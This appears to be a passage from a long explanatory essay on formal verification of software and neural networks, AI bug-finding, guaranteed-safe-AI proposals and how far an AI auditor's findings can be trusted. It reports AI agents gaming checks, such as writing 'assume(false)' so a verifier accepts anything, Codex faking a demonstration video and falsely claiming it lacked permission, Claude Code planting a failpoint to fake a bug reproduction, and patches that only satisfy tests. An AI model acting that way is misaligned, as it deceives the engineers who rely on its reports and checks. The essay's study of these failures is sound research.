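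In 2026, Kiran Gopinathan similarly found two faults in a verified file-compression program, both outside what the proofs covered. He had Claude attack the program overnight with 16 parallel fuzzers. He first removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up early on learning that the code was verified (kirancodes.me). The program's own code produced no memory errors over 105 million executions (quoted in jmason.ie, 2026).

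These cases are good evidence that proofs remove the errors they cover. The bugs were concentrated in a small amount of code and text around each proof, which suggests that reviewers should spend their time there.

### What did Anthropic and Theorem prove?

The strongest evidence so far that AI can raise confidence in software comes from Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026). The company and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

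The work started from tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz project continually fuzzes widely used open-source software. For each library, programmers have written one or more entry points, small programs that take a string of bytes and pass it to the library. Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into theorems of this form:

for every input b shorter than 64 MiB, the compiled program, run on b in the modelled computer, exits normally

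"Exits normally" excludes crashes, memory errors and failed assertions, which are checks programmers add to stop a program when something is wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved such theorems for 239 entry points in a few weeks, and that the Rocq proof assistant's kernel checked them. The number of possible inputs below that size has more than 150 million digits. None of five million random tests of FFmpeg included a frame with 65,536 slices, but a proof of this kind would have to cover that frame along with every other.

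OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions takes around 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction. Nobody has to read these lines if Rocq's proof-checking kernel is sound, but that can't be assumed, since an earlier Claude model found bugs in Rocq.

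Attempting the proofs also exposed real bugs. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library that many programs use to read structured text.

If one of these theorems rules out a crash, no later AI model can find that crash, however capable it is, unless the proof checker or the formal model of the machine is wrong. An AI bug search that finds nothing doesn't give this guarantee, because a newer AI model may find bugs the first one missed, as happened with Firefox.

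The theorems have a limited scope, though:

- They cover what each entry point runs. A function that no test calls could still crash.
- They apply to programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor design that few ordinary computers use. A laptop or phone runs different machine code, produced from the same source.
- The modelled computer runs one thread at a time, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified version of Linux. It has no faulty hardware and doesn't load shared libraries while the program runs.
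- Where Claude had to repair a library first, the theorem is about the repaired version. Users of the old one gain nothing until they update.

All 239 proofs also depend on the same description of RISC-V and Linux, so one mistake in it could undermine many of them. But reviewers can concentrate on that one description and test it by running programs on real hardware and comparing the results. Anthropic is publishing the parts that people have to trust, along with many of the proofs, and has invited others to check them.

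The most important limit is the choice of property, since a program can be proved never to crash and still give the wrong output. A decompression library that returned an empty file for every archive would never crash. Mythos Preview's method of forging certificates in wolfSSL didn't depend on a crash either. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that breaks the implicit rules a program should follow. Such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, and a proof that a program never crashes mostly doesn't rule them out.

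The result is so credible partly because the property is narrow. Almost everyone agrees that a library shouldn't crash on a malformed file, programmers had already written the tests, and no AI model had to guess what each library was for. Theorems about what a program should do have less of this advantage.

### Can proofs go beyond crashes?

Several projects have tried to prove more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Anthropic used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows RFC 1950, the public standard for its data format. People wrote this standard and used it for decades before anyone attempted the proof.

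Andrews and Zhang (2026) explain in *Formalizing CPython* that Python has a manual but no precise written definition, and in practice "Python" means whatever the program CPython does. They had Claude Opus 5.5 copy CPython's functions into Lean, then tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything about it. By November, 4,071 functions had passed a check by a second AI agent. Having to state exactly what each function does in odd cases led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that could crash Python or corrupt its memory.

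A copy made this way shows what Python does, which isn't always what it should do. An accurate copy also contains Python's bugs, and somebody has to decide which odd behaviour to keep. Testing can't guarantee that a copy is accurate, either. Anthropic's project included a verified interpreter for part of Python, and OpenNET says its results matched CPython's on 99.95% of 1.7 million random programs. The two differed on roughly 850 programs, all of them known edge cases.

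Other teams have worked to make the modelled machine more realistic. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers the whole run of a Linux program on x86, the design in most PCs and servers. x86 is harder to describe than RISC-V, but a proof about the finished machine code applies to the program people actually run, so the compiler doesn't have to be trusted. CompCert's developers instead tried to make the compiler itself trustworthy.

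In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the messaging app Signal's unmodified code, compiled for the kind of processor found in most phones. One property is authentication, which Lowe's attack had defeated in the older protocol. Another is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

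There are thus about 250 lines of proof for each trusted line, so people have far less to read than the whole proof. But the 26,000 trusted lines are still as long as a book, and a reader could fail to notice that an assumption is missing. At 100 lines an hour, reading them would take 260 hours, or more than six working weeks.

### What if nobody trusts the verifier either?

Programmers often use verifiers that rely on another program for the hard reasoning. Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, turns a program and its specification into logical formulas and sends them to a solver called z3. Each formula describes a situation in which the program would break its specification. If z3 reports that every formula is "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such situation exists, Verus accepts the program.

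A solver that finds a counterexample can display it for anyone to check. When it reports that there is none, it normally leaves nothing to inspect, and a wrong answer looks exactly like a right one. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, had AI agents build a system that accepts such an answer only with a certificate, a list of steps that a small checker can follow. A tiny example has four conditions:

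1. x or y is true.
2. x is true or y is false.
3. x is false or y is true.
4. x is false or y is false.

If x were false, condition 1 would make y true and condition 2 would make it false, so x must be true. But when x is true, conditions 3 and 4 contradict each other in the same way. The certificate lists the conditions to use at each step, so the checker doesn't have to search and can be simple enough to prove correct.

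Most formats have two such checkers, written by different agents and each with its own proof. In a test on 20 Rust packages, the system certified all 3,726 of the z3 answers that Verus needed. But Philipp found soundness defects in five solvers, including z3, and in three existing proof checkers. So z3 can give a wrong answer that leads Verus to a false result, although it gave no wrong answers in this sample. Accidental errors of this kind seem to be rare in ordinary work, but that gives little assurance against an AI agent that is looking for one.

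Agents also have easier ways to cheat. Philipp cites a model that learned to write "assume(false)", which makes the verifier accept any program by having it treat a falsehood as true. A keyword search can catch this trick, but not a specification whose assumptions contradict each other less obviously.

One of the system's own checkers at first had a specification that was too weak. The proof showed that the checker judged certificates correctly, but it didn't cover how the checker reported its judgement. When somebody deliberately swapped the commands that end the program, Verus still accepted the program, which printed "verified" for every certificate it had rejected. The agents then extended the specification so that the program could print "verified" only where the claim had a proof. A few lines that do the printing must still be trusted without proof.

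In this system, people review the specifications but never the code or proofs. After review, the system freezes each specification so an agent that can't prove its program correct can't quietly change it to make the task easier. Philipp concedes that freezing only protects a specification from changes, and that "a wrong specification can be frozen". In tests with planted defects, the verified checkers stopped every attack, while the tools that enforced the rules failed in six places before repairs.

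### Can AI write the specifications?

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would make proofs easy to produce and that the difficulty would move to defining the specification. He contrasted this with seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof to verify. He thought writing specifications would still need expertise but be "vastly easier and quicker" than writing proofs by hand. He said AI agents could help by translating specifications between formal and ordinary language, and he considered the risk of losing something in translation manageable.

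His forecast about cost has held up well. The evidence on translation is more worrying. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which an AI agent got 89.5% of its graduate-level mathematical statements to compile in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. If both figures are shares of all the statements, about a third of those that compiled meant something different from the original. Lean can't catch these errors, because compiling a statement checks only that it is well formed.

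Descriptions of real software have the same problem. Researchers asked Claude to describe how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Its answer passed every automatic check, but it essentially described the textbook version of the method and bore little resemblance to etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but around 46% for matching the program.

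A second AI model can review the first one's work but will miss some errors. In a study of specifications for Verus, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones. If 60.5% of specifications were faithful, and a judge approved all of these and a quarter of the rest, about 14% of the approved specifications would be wrong. This is only an illustration, because the two rates come from different tasks, but a company that relied on hundreds of specifications would notice an error rate near that.

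Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, which gives them a reason to stress how much expertise it needs. Newer models may do better than those in the studies, but they still can't read a requirement that nobody recorded. Krentsel and colleagues point out that adding more AI reviewers doesn't remove the risk when they all read the same incomplete documents.

But some faults in specifications are easy to test for. One can test for vacuity by asking for a single example that meets all the assumptions, a test the theorem about 3^x = 5 would have failed at once. One can test for weakness by writing deliberately bad programs and checking whether any satisfy the specification, as the program that returns an empty list does. An AI model could produce thousands of such programs, and people would need to review only those that passed. Running the mathematical model and the real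 program on the same inputs also exposes some differences between them. These methods depend on a person or AI system thinking of the right kind of bad program, but they provide a mechanical oracle for part of the search.

The coding assistant's gatekeeper would benefit from this. Its specification protects only F, the set of files that the user had when the assistant started. A document that the user writes ten minutes later isn't in F, so a gatekeeper that let the assistant delete it would still meet the specification, and the proof would be correct. The company could extend F to include new files as they appear, but the assistant has to be able to delete the temporary files it creates, so somebody would also have to define which files belong to the user and which to the assistant.

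## What can be proved about an AI model itself?

The gatekeeper that protects a user's files is ordinary software, as is most of what surrounds a language model, including the sandbox that isolates it, the permission system that controls which tools it may use, and the code that trains it. People wrote these programs for purposes they can state, so they can write specifications for them, much as they would for a compression library. For example, a sandbox's specification might be that no program inside it can connect to an address outside an approved list.

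The model itself consists of weights, often billions of numbers set automatically during training. An engineer can state exactly what the weights compute, because the computation uses only multiplication, addition and a few simple functions. But nobody can yet write down in full what the weights should compute, and a proof checker can't work with a condition like "be helpful and do no harm."

Proofs about the surrounding software can still limit the damage a model does, whatever its weights contain. But they hold only if the software is configured as they assume. A proof about a sandbox's code could have prevented the January 2026 incident with Claude Opus 4.6 only if it had also covered the misconfiguration that connected the model to the internet. A proven gatekeeper also can't stop a coding assistant from writing a program with a security hole, because the assistant's job is to write programs.

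### How can anyone prove something about a neural network?

Researchers can prove some properties of the weights directly, by calculating limits on a network's output over a whole range of inputs. Suppose a picture has two pixels with brightness x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and a single unit decides whether the picture shows a warning light. It computes

s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ − 0.5

and answers "yes" if s is positive. For a picture with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, s is 0.7, so the answer is yes.

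If each pixel can change by up to 0.1, the score is lowest when x₁ is as small as possible and x₂ is as large as possible, which gives 3 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.2. This is still positive, so one calculation proves that the answer stays the same for every picture in the range. If each pixel can change by up to 0.2, the lowest score is −0.3, at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.5, and that picture is a counterexample.

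This property is called robustness. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, define it for a network that gives each possible class a score. If x₀ is the original input, y its correct class and f_j(x) the score for class j, the network is robust at x₀ when:

for every x that differs from x₀ by at most ε in each entry, f_y(x) > f_j(x) for every class j other than y

Networks with more than one unit are harder to analyse because the units share inputs. Suppose one unit computes a = x₁ + x₂, another computes b = x₁ − x₂, and the network answers yes if a − b − 0.25 is positive. If each input can change by up to 0.1, a lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and b between 0.1 and 0.5. The simplest method combines the smallest a with the largest b and gets −0.05, so it can't prove that the answer stays yes. But a is smallest when x₁ is 0.5 and b is largest when x₁ is 0.7, so no picture has both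 values. If the verifier splits the range of x₁ at 0.6 and checks each half separately, the lower limit is 0.05 in both halves, which proves that the answer stays yes.

Splitting the range of each of 100 inputs in half would create about 10³⁰ pieces, too many to check, so practical verifiers calculate tighter limits and choose their splits carefully.

### What size of network can verifiers handle?

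The best public record is an annual competition for verifiers. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Eleven did so in July 2026, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the networks and properties they had to deal with. These are some of them:

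| Network | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewording a sentence doesn't change its label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advice meets set conditions |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Tiny changes to the pixels don't change the label |
| Power-grid planner | 4,000–680,000 | Its plans break the grid's limits by no more than a set tolerance |
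| VGGNet-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Changes to anything from one pixel to all of them don't change the label |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, by proof or counterexample. That is a high share, but people design many of these problems with the verifiers' limits in mind. The competition included two transformers, the kind of network behind language models, but the team that proposed them deliberately made them shallow and narrow. They are nearly 2,000 times smaller than VGGNet-16.

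A proof of robustness can fail because the network is too large to check or because it isn't robust. One set of problems used networks trained specially to make such proofs succeed on small colour photographs. One of these networks labelled 57% of the original photographs correctly, but its answer could be proved to stay correct for only 35% when each colour value could change by up to 8/255. Even a complete set of robustness proofs would show only that similar inputs get the same answer, so somebody would still have to supply the correct label for each original photograph.

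The sentence classifier shows how much harder it is to specify a property of language. Its task includes recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of a sentence, found the smallest box containing all the resulting lists, and used verifiers to try to prove that every point in the box gets the same label. A rewording they didn't generate may lie outside the box, so the proof may not cover it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, which is far larger than the classifier.

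*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains why a proof about every input to a whole language model is out of reach if prompts are limited only in length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. A verifier that can only ask the model questions might have to try them all. One that reads the weights can do better, as in the two-pixel example, but it needs a set of inputs with a simple mathematical description, and "every request an honest customer might make" doesn't have one.

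### Can the verifiers be wrong?

Neural-network verifiers, like proof checkers, have had soundness bugs. Some arise because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, 100 million plus 1 rounds to 100 million. Starting from 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million therefore gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. Two programs that run the same network but do the arithmetic in a different order can therefore get different results, and a proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for either program.

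Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this into an attack on MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which should always produce either a proof or a counterexample given enough time. They changed the brightness of an image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, then tried tiny random changes, looking for one where rounding errors altered the network's answer. They tested 64 images on five standard ways of running the network and found counterexamples to MIPVerify's certificates in 82 of the 320 cases. Ordinary certificates probably fail much less often, because these images were chosen to be borderline, but an attacker can choose borderline images too.

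Jia and Rinard point out that certifying a slightly larger range than necessary is no guarantee against rounding errors, because the errors can be much larger in some networks. Some verifiers track the rounding instead, but their proofs then hold only for particular ways of running the network. A company that moved its model to a different chip might have to verify it again.

An attacker who can also design the network has an easier job. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) used rounding errors to build networks that were less robust than a complete verifier calculated. This matters to anyone who accepts a stranger's network because it comes with a certificate. It may also matter when developers train a network to pass a verifier, since training tends to reinforce whatever exploits a grader's errors.

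Other bugs are plain programming mistakes, and they are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answer to a difficult problem. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proving every property in a set of vision-transformer problems. No other team could find a counterexample, but the organisers later found that the result was unsound.

Zhou and colleagues built problems with known answers to test verifiers. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points and to be robust almost everywhere else. They kept 206 of these planted counterexamples, which strong automated attacks had failed to find, including one attack that made 5,000 search steps from each of 1,000 starting points. Any verifier that claimed to prove a network robust around one of these counterexamples had to be wrong.

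Three of the four verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested made this mistake. The 2023 version of Marabou certified 19 of the 20 faulty vision-transformer cases. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both failed on networks that average neighbouring values, because both relied on a software library that assumed the averaged groups never overlapped. When the groups did overlap, the library gave wrong limits without warning. Somebody who ran both verifiers as a cross-check would have seen them agree. The library's developers fixed the bug after the researchers sent them the test cases.

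The competition now includes problems of this kind, and also networks built from logic puzzles whose answers the organisers know in advance. Eight of the 13 verifiers in 2026 gave at least one answer that counted as incorrect. α,β-CROWN had one, NeuralSAT had 94, and a newcomer called Agate had 955. The count includes cases where a verifier reported a counterexample but failed to supply a valid one, so not all of these answers are false proofs. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug in the code that prepared its counterexamples.

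The organisers also had to correct how they judged answers. To allow for rounding, earlier competitions accepted counterexamples whose inputs lay slightly outside the permitted range. One verifier could therefore correctly prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could be marked right. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly within the range.

### Could a proof guarantee that an AI system is safe?

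Robustness is a long way from safety. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to close the distance with three components:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings
- a **safety specification**, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a **verifier**, which proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or puts a limit on the probability that it doesn't

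For the coding assistant, the world model might cover the disk, the network and the people who depend on the files. The verifier might show that the yearly chance of an unacceptable loss is below one in a million.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't justify that much confidence. OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months before its release, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day. They also note that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence for the value of theory, but it supports the value of proof less strongly. Andrew Dickson, a critic of the proposal, notes that engineers' models of real structures give estimates, not guarantees, of how those structures will behave.

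Dickson's main objection is to the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules that a proof could use, and nobody could collect enough data about the starting conditions. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do might mean simulating years of activity in a human body, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of activity in one very simple cell. Dickson also cites the formal verification of software for landing the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof ruled out certain faults in the program, but it did not show that the rover would land safely.

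Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replies that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events and that engineers have formal models of their own fields. That doesn't help much if nobody can do the calculations. His better argument is that engineers can design systems to be easy to verify, so they don't have to verify existing ones. For example, they don't need a model of the human body to prove that a DNA synthesiser won't make any sequence on a list of known pathogens.

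The world model doesn't have to be exact, either. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to allow for more than can really happen, where feasible. The verifier did the same in the two-pixel example when it allowed an impossible combination of a and b. That could never have produced a false proof, but it did make the proof fail until the verifier split the range. A looser world model can make proofs fail in the same way. A world model that included everything people might do with a chatbot's answers would include disasters, so no proof of safety would succeed.

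The safety specification is the weakest of the three components. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally, although researchers have proposed definitions. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a range of them weighted by probability, but this won't help if all the specifications leave out the same kind of harm.

The old software bugs make this problem harder. Suppose the specification is that a coding assistant must not crash anybody else's computer. In a world model based on how OpenBSD was supposed to work, the malformed acknowledgement behind the SACK bug would have been harmless. Until 2026, someone could therefore have used that model to prove, wrongly, that an assistant free to send such messages would never crash an OpenBSD machine. The company could prevent this by allowing only well-formed messages, as Omohundro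 would presumably recommend. But a series of ordinary requests can also trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, and an assistant that can't send ordinary requests would be of little use.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, also criticized verifiers in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He argued that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and that results which treat rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to real models. Calling such results irrelevant goes too far, because Jia and Rinard had to look for borderline images. His point about size still holds, since the largest network in the 2026 competition had 138 million parameters.

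Hatfield-Dodds also thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that it matches reality. He would rather people spent the time listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. Writing down a world model could help with that, since it gives critics definite assumptions to attack, much as a safety case does. But people may pay less attention to the assumptions once a proof depends on them.

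Some supporters of formal proof want to verify what AI produces rather than the large models themselves. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that people should give up on automatically deploying powerful neural networks and instead have AI write ordinary programs, together with proofs that they are correct, and deploy those. Omohundro likewise wants untrusted AI systems to submit designs with proofs that a simple, trusted program can check.

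Hatfield-Dodds likes verified software but doubts that it can replace AI models, because hand-written rules can't match machine learning at the tasks it does best. He adds that a tool that only recommends actions becomes an agent once somebody writes a loop to carry them out. Both sides support proofs about software designed to be verified, but they disagree about how much of the danger from AI such software can remove. For a general-purpose assistant, the sceptics have the better case so far.

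### Can interpretability supply proofs?

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, often replace part of it with a simpler stand-in network. The stand-in has "features" that people can label, such as one that becomes active when a text is about disease. If people could prove that the stand-in behaves like the original, they could write specifications about its features instead of the original's billions of weights.

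*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) reports the first formal guarantees of this kind for language models, covering five open models with up to about two billion parameters. The results are discouraging. In one example, the most active features for a sentence about growing a pathogen concerned dangerous microbes. After a small change of wording, they concerned workplace culture, and a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

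They then calculated how far a stand-in's output could differ from the original's over a range of reworded inputs. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the difference was substantial in every layer and grew in later ones. Retraining one stand-in with the verifier in mind cut the proven limit on the difference by about 90%. Even so, they could prove for only two or three of its 20 most active features that the feature would stay in the top 20 when the wording changed. Part of the cause is GPT-2 itself, whose next-word prediction changed in 21% of cases when a single word was replaced by a synonym.

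Ladner and Althoff had to check each layer separately, because verifiers can't yet track a range of inputs through a whole language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves limits on how GPT-2 distributes its attention among words, but only in the first two layers and for a few sample texts. These are useful steps towards describing what a model does, but they don't establish which features ought to be active.

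### What does AI bug-finding change?

AI has already made verifiers easier to build. Two researchers at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to make one called Vibecheck in two months. Ladner and colleagues report that it came second in the 2026 competition and settled 3,108 problems in the main track, and that none of its answers counted as incorrect. Nobody has proved that Vibecheck is sound, so these results are evidence from testing, although the test included planted counterexamples.

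A verifier is an ordinary program, so people can also prove things about it. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (2025) explores whether language models can write the rules that verifiers use to calculate limits, with a check that each rule is sound for every possible input. The proofs by Anthropic and Theorem suggest that this labour is becoming practical. The competition's organisers want verifiers to eventually supply a proof with every claim of robustness, for a separate program to check.

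Verifiers, like proof checkers, should be good targets for an AI bug search, since anyone can check a suspected counterexample by running the network on it and seeing whether the answer changes. An AI model could read a verifier's code, notice an assumption such as the one about overlapping groups, and build a small network that violates it. Zhou and colleagues needed a special training method to plant their counterexamples, and their test problems could reveal a bug only if one of the 26 networks happened to trigger it.

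There is no such test for the definition of harm. An AI model can suggest definitions and look for cases they handle badly, but people have to decide whether each case is harmful, and they may disagree. A company could soon have affordable proofs that its gatekeeper preserves every protected file and that a small network recognises delete commands however someone changes the spacing. The company would still have to work out what else the assistant could do that customers would regret.

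## Which findings of an AI auditor can be checked without trusting it?

Suppose the company that sells the coding assistant asks an AI auditor to examine its gatekeeper, the small program that every file operation must pass through. If the auditor reports a sequence of commands that deletes a protected file, an engineer can run the commands on a test machine and see whether the file disappears, regardless of whether the auditor is skilled, careless or dishonest. If the auditor gives a clean verdict, meaning that it found nothing wrong, the engineer has nothing to run and can't tell from the verdict whether the auditor studied every line or none.

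The engineer could search again, but no number of searches that find nothing would show that there are no bugs. Dijkstra made the same point about testing.

Unlike other claims that a bug is absent, one backed by a machine-checked proof can be checked without trusting the AI that made it. Anthropic and Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries, and anyone with a big enough computer can rerun the proof checker without knowing how Claude found the proofs or what it was trying to do. They still have to trust the specification, the checker and the model of the machine.

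Most audits don't come with a proof. They produce a list of suspected bugs, and say nothing about the rest of the code.

### What does an audit of 1,000 files produce?

Suppose a program has 1,000 files and 10 of them contain a serious defect. An auditor detects 70% of the defects and raises a false alarm on 5% of the sound files. On average, the results are:

| | Defective files | Sound files |
|---|---|---|
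| Auditor reports a bug | 7 | 49.5 |
| Auditor reports nothing | 3 | 940.5 |

The auditor sends in about 57 reports, of which only 12% are true. If each report includes a demonstration, the engineers can run them all and discard the reports whose demonstrations fail, which leaves the seven real bugs. Niels Provos's bug-finding system also validates suspected bugs by running code.

Running the demonstrations does not reveal any of the three defects that the auditor missed. A clean verdict on a single file still lowers the chance of a defect in that file from 1% to about 0.3%. But an attacker needs only one defect in the whole program. If the auditor's misses are independent, the chance that it catches all ten defects is 0.7^10, or about 3%.

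A high share of valid reports therefore doesn't show that an audit was thorough. Outside security firms judged 94.2% of the Anthropic candidates they reviewed to be valid. To match that rate in this example, the auditor could raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 2,300 sound files. Engineers would have far fewer false alarms to check, but the same three defects would still be in the program.

Engineers who demand a demonstration can also discard real bugs. If the auditor can demonstrate only 80% of the defects it detects, the engineers confirm 5.6 bugs on average, and 4.4 remain in the code. *Finding Bugs using LLMs*, by an engineer at the database company Materialize, describes how Claude Code failed to reproduce a real bug and was ready to give up until the engineer spotted its mistake.

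### Who pays for the false reports?

Somebody has to run the demonstrations, and many reports don't include one. The project behind the data-transfer tool curl used to pay people who found vulnerabilities in it. According to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026), by mid-2025 about 20% of the reports were worthless AI-generated text and only about 5% were valid. The maintainers therefore had to read about 20 reports for each real vulnerability, compared with eight in the example above. In January 2026 curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, announced that the payments would end. AI-generated text was only part of the problem, since most of the invalid reports were not classified as AI-generated, although some of those may have been AI-written too.

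Ding and colleagues think that, because of AI, a clear, well-organised report no longer suggests that its writer did careful work, so maintainers can't use clarity to decide which reports to read first. Anybody can now produce such a report in seconds, and any mistake may be several steps into a plausible argument about the code. The survey also cites a 2024 experiment in which models reported vulnerabilities in harmless code, apparently because the request implied that there was something to find.

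Correct reports also take work to handle. *Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (Li and Song, 2026) relays an account from Linux kernel maintainers that AI-generated reports rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Enough of them were correct that the project needed more maintainers. Fixing a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks on average, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

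A demonstration shows that a failure can happen, but maintainers also need to know how much it matters. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that the severity rating was wrong for 14 of 27 Mythos findings, and too high for 13 of those. Severity depends on how people use the program and what access an attacker would already need, which is hard to work out from source code. In *Bug Finding Considered Harmful?*, Keles (2026), a software-testing researcher who had filed more than 500 bug reports in a month, wondered whether bugs that billions of people had never run into were important.

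Sometimes the auditor can also demonstrate severity by building a working attack. Help Net Security describes a test in which Mythos Preview had five attempts at each of 50 known vulnerabilities in Firefox's JavaScript engine. In 72.4% of the attempts, it turned a crash into an attack that could run any code the attacker chose. A working attack is much better evidence of severity than a rating, but building one takes more work, and some developers restrict their models from doing it.

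How people set up an auditor seems to matter as much as the model. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the software engineer Dan Luu recounts that an acquaintance spent a day going through false reports from Mythos that Anthropic had forwarded to the acquaintance's employer. Luu, using a model that was probably weaker, had no known false alarms. Having several agents check each alleged bug independently helped most, especially if some had instructions to be contrarian. This is one person's experience, and "no known false alarms" is itself a sort of clean verdict, but the account fits the wide gap between curl's results and Cloudflare's.

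### Can an auditor fake a demonstration?

In mid-2025, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, faked a demonstration for Luu, who had asked it to find the change that introduced a bug into a program. The agent named several changes that couldn't be right and then a plausible one, which it claimed to have confirmed with a test. Luu asked for a video of the complete program running in a normal browser. The agent falsely said it didn't have permission and offered a video made with a browser-automation tool instead.

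The agent had built an artificial browser environment to produce the failure in the video, which convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried both versions by hand, the bug didn't behave that way.

The engineer at Materialize saw a subtler case, in which Claude Code added the bug it was trying to verify and then claimed to have reproduced it. It had inserted a failpoint, a deliberate fault that testers use to see how a program handles failure, and this completely changed the order of the program's operations. Anyone who ran the demonstration would have seen the modified program fail, but that wouldn't show that the original program had the bug.

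Demonstrating a bug removes the need to trust the auditor only if somebody else controls the conditions. *Agentic Bug Reproduction for Effective Automated Program Repair at Google* (Cheng, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) defines a bug reproduction test as one that fails while the bug is present and passes once developers have resolved it. The second condition excludes tests that always fail. To check both conditions, an engineer would run the test on a fresh copy of the original program, in an environment the auditor didn't build, and again after the repair. Materialize checks its findings with test frameworks it already had, and has found hundreds of valuable bugs that its existing tests missed.

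Repairing the bug raises a separate problem, because "this patch fixes the bug" is a claim that no way of triggering it remains. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious and complicated vulnerabilities. A patch counted as successful if it closed every known route to an attack and didn't wrongly change the program's behavior. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that satisfied the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause.

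If the gatekeeper had such a patch, it might block the exact commands in the auditor's report but still allow the same deletion by another command. The reproduction test would still fail before the patch and pass after it, as the definition requires. Ordinary repairs probably go better than these six, since the researchers chose difficult vulnerabilities and in some trials gave the models incomplete or incorrect information. But the auditor's original demonstration can't show that a repair is complete.

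### What do clean verdicts miss?

Claude Opus 4.6 reported no problems in Lean's official kernel. Its report looked the same as a correct one until people using newer models found several soundness bugs in the kernel.

A comparison of three newer models suggests how much one auditor can miss. Mitchell (2026), in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, reports that the security company Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 search the same versions of three open-source projects. The models produced 446 findings, which Echo reduced to 121 distinct issues by removing repeats, false alarms, documented behaviour and unreachable bugs. Of these issues, 100 were found by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

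These numbers allow a rough capture-recapture estimate of what all three missed. Suppose each model independently has the same chance p of finding any given flaw. Then:

(flaws found by exactly two models) ÷ (flaws found by exactly one) = p ÷ (1 − p)

Here the ratio is 20 ÷ 100, so p is 1/6. The chance that all three models miss a flaw is (5/6)³, or 58%. The 121 issues they found would then be the other 42% of a total of about 287, leaving about 166 that no model found. Under the same assumptions, all three models should agree on 1.3 flaws, and they agreed on one.

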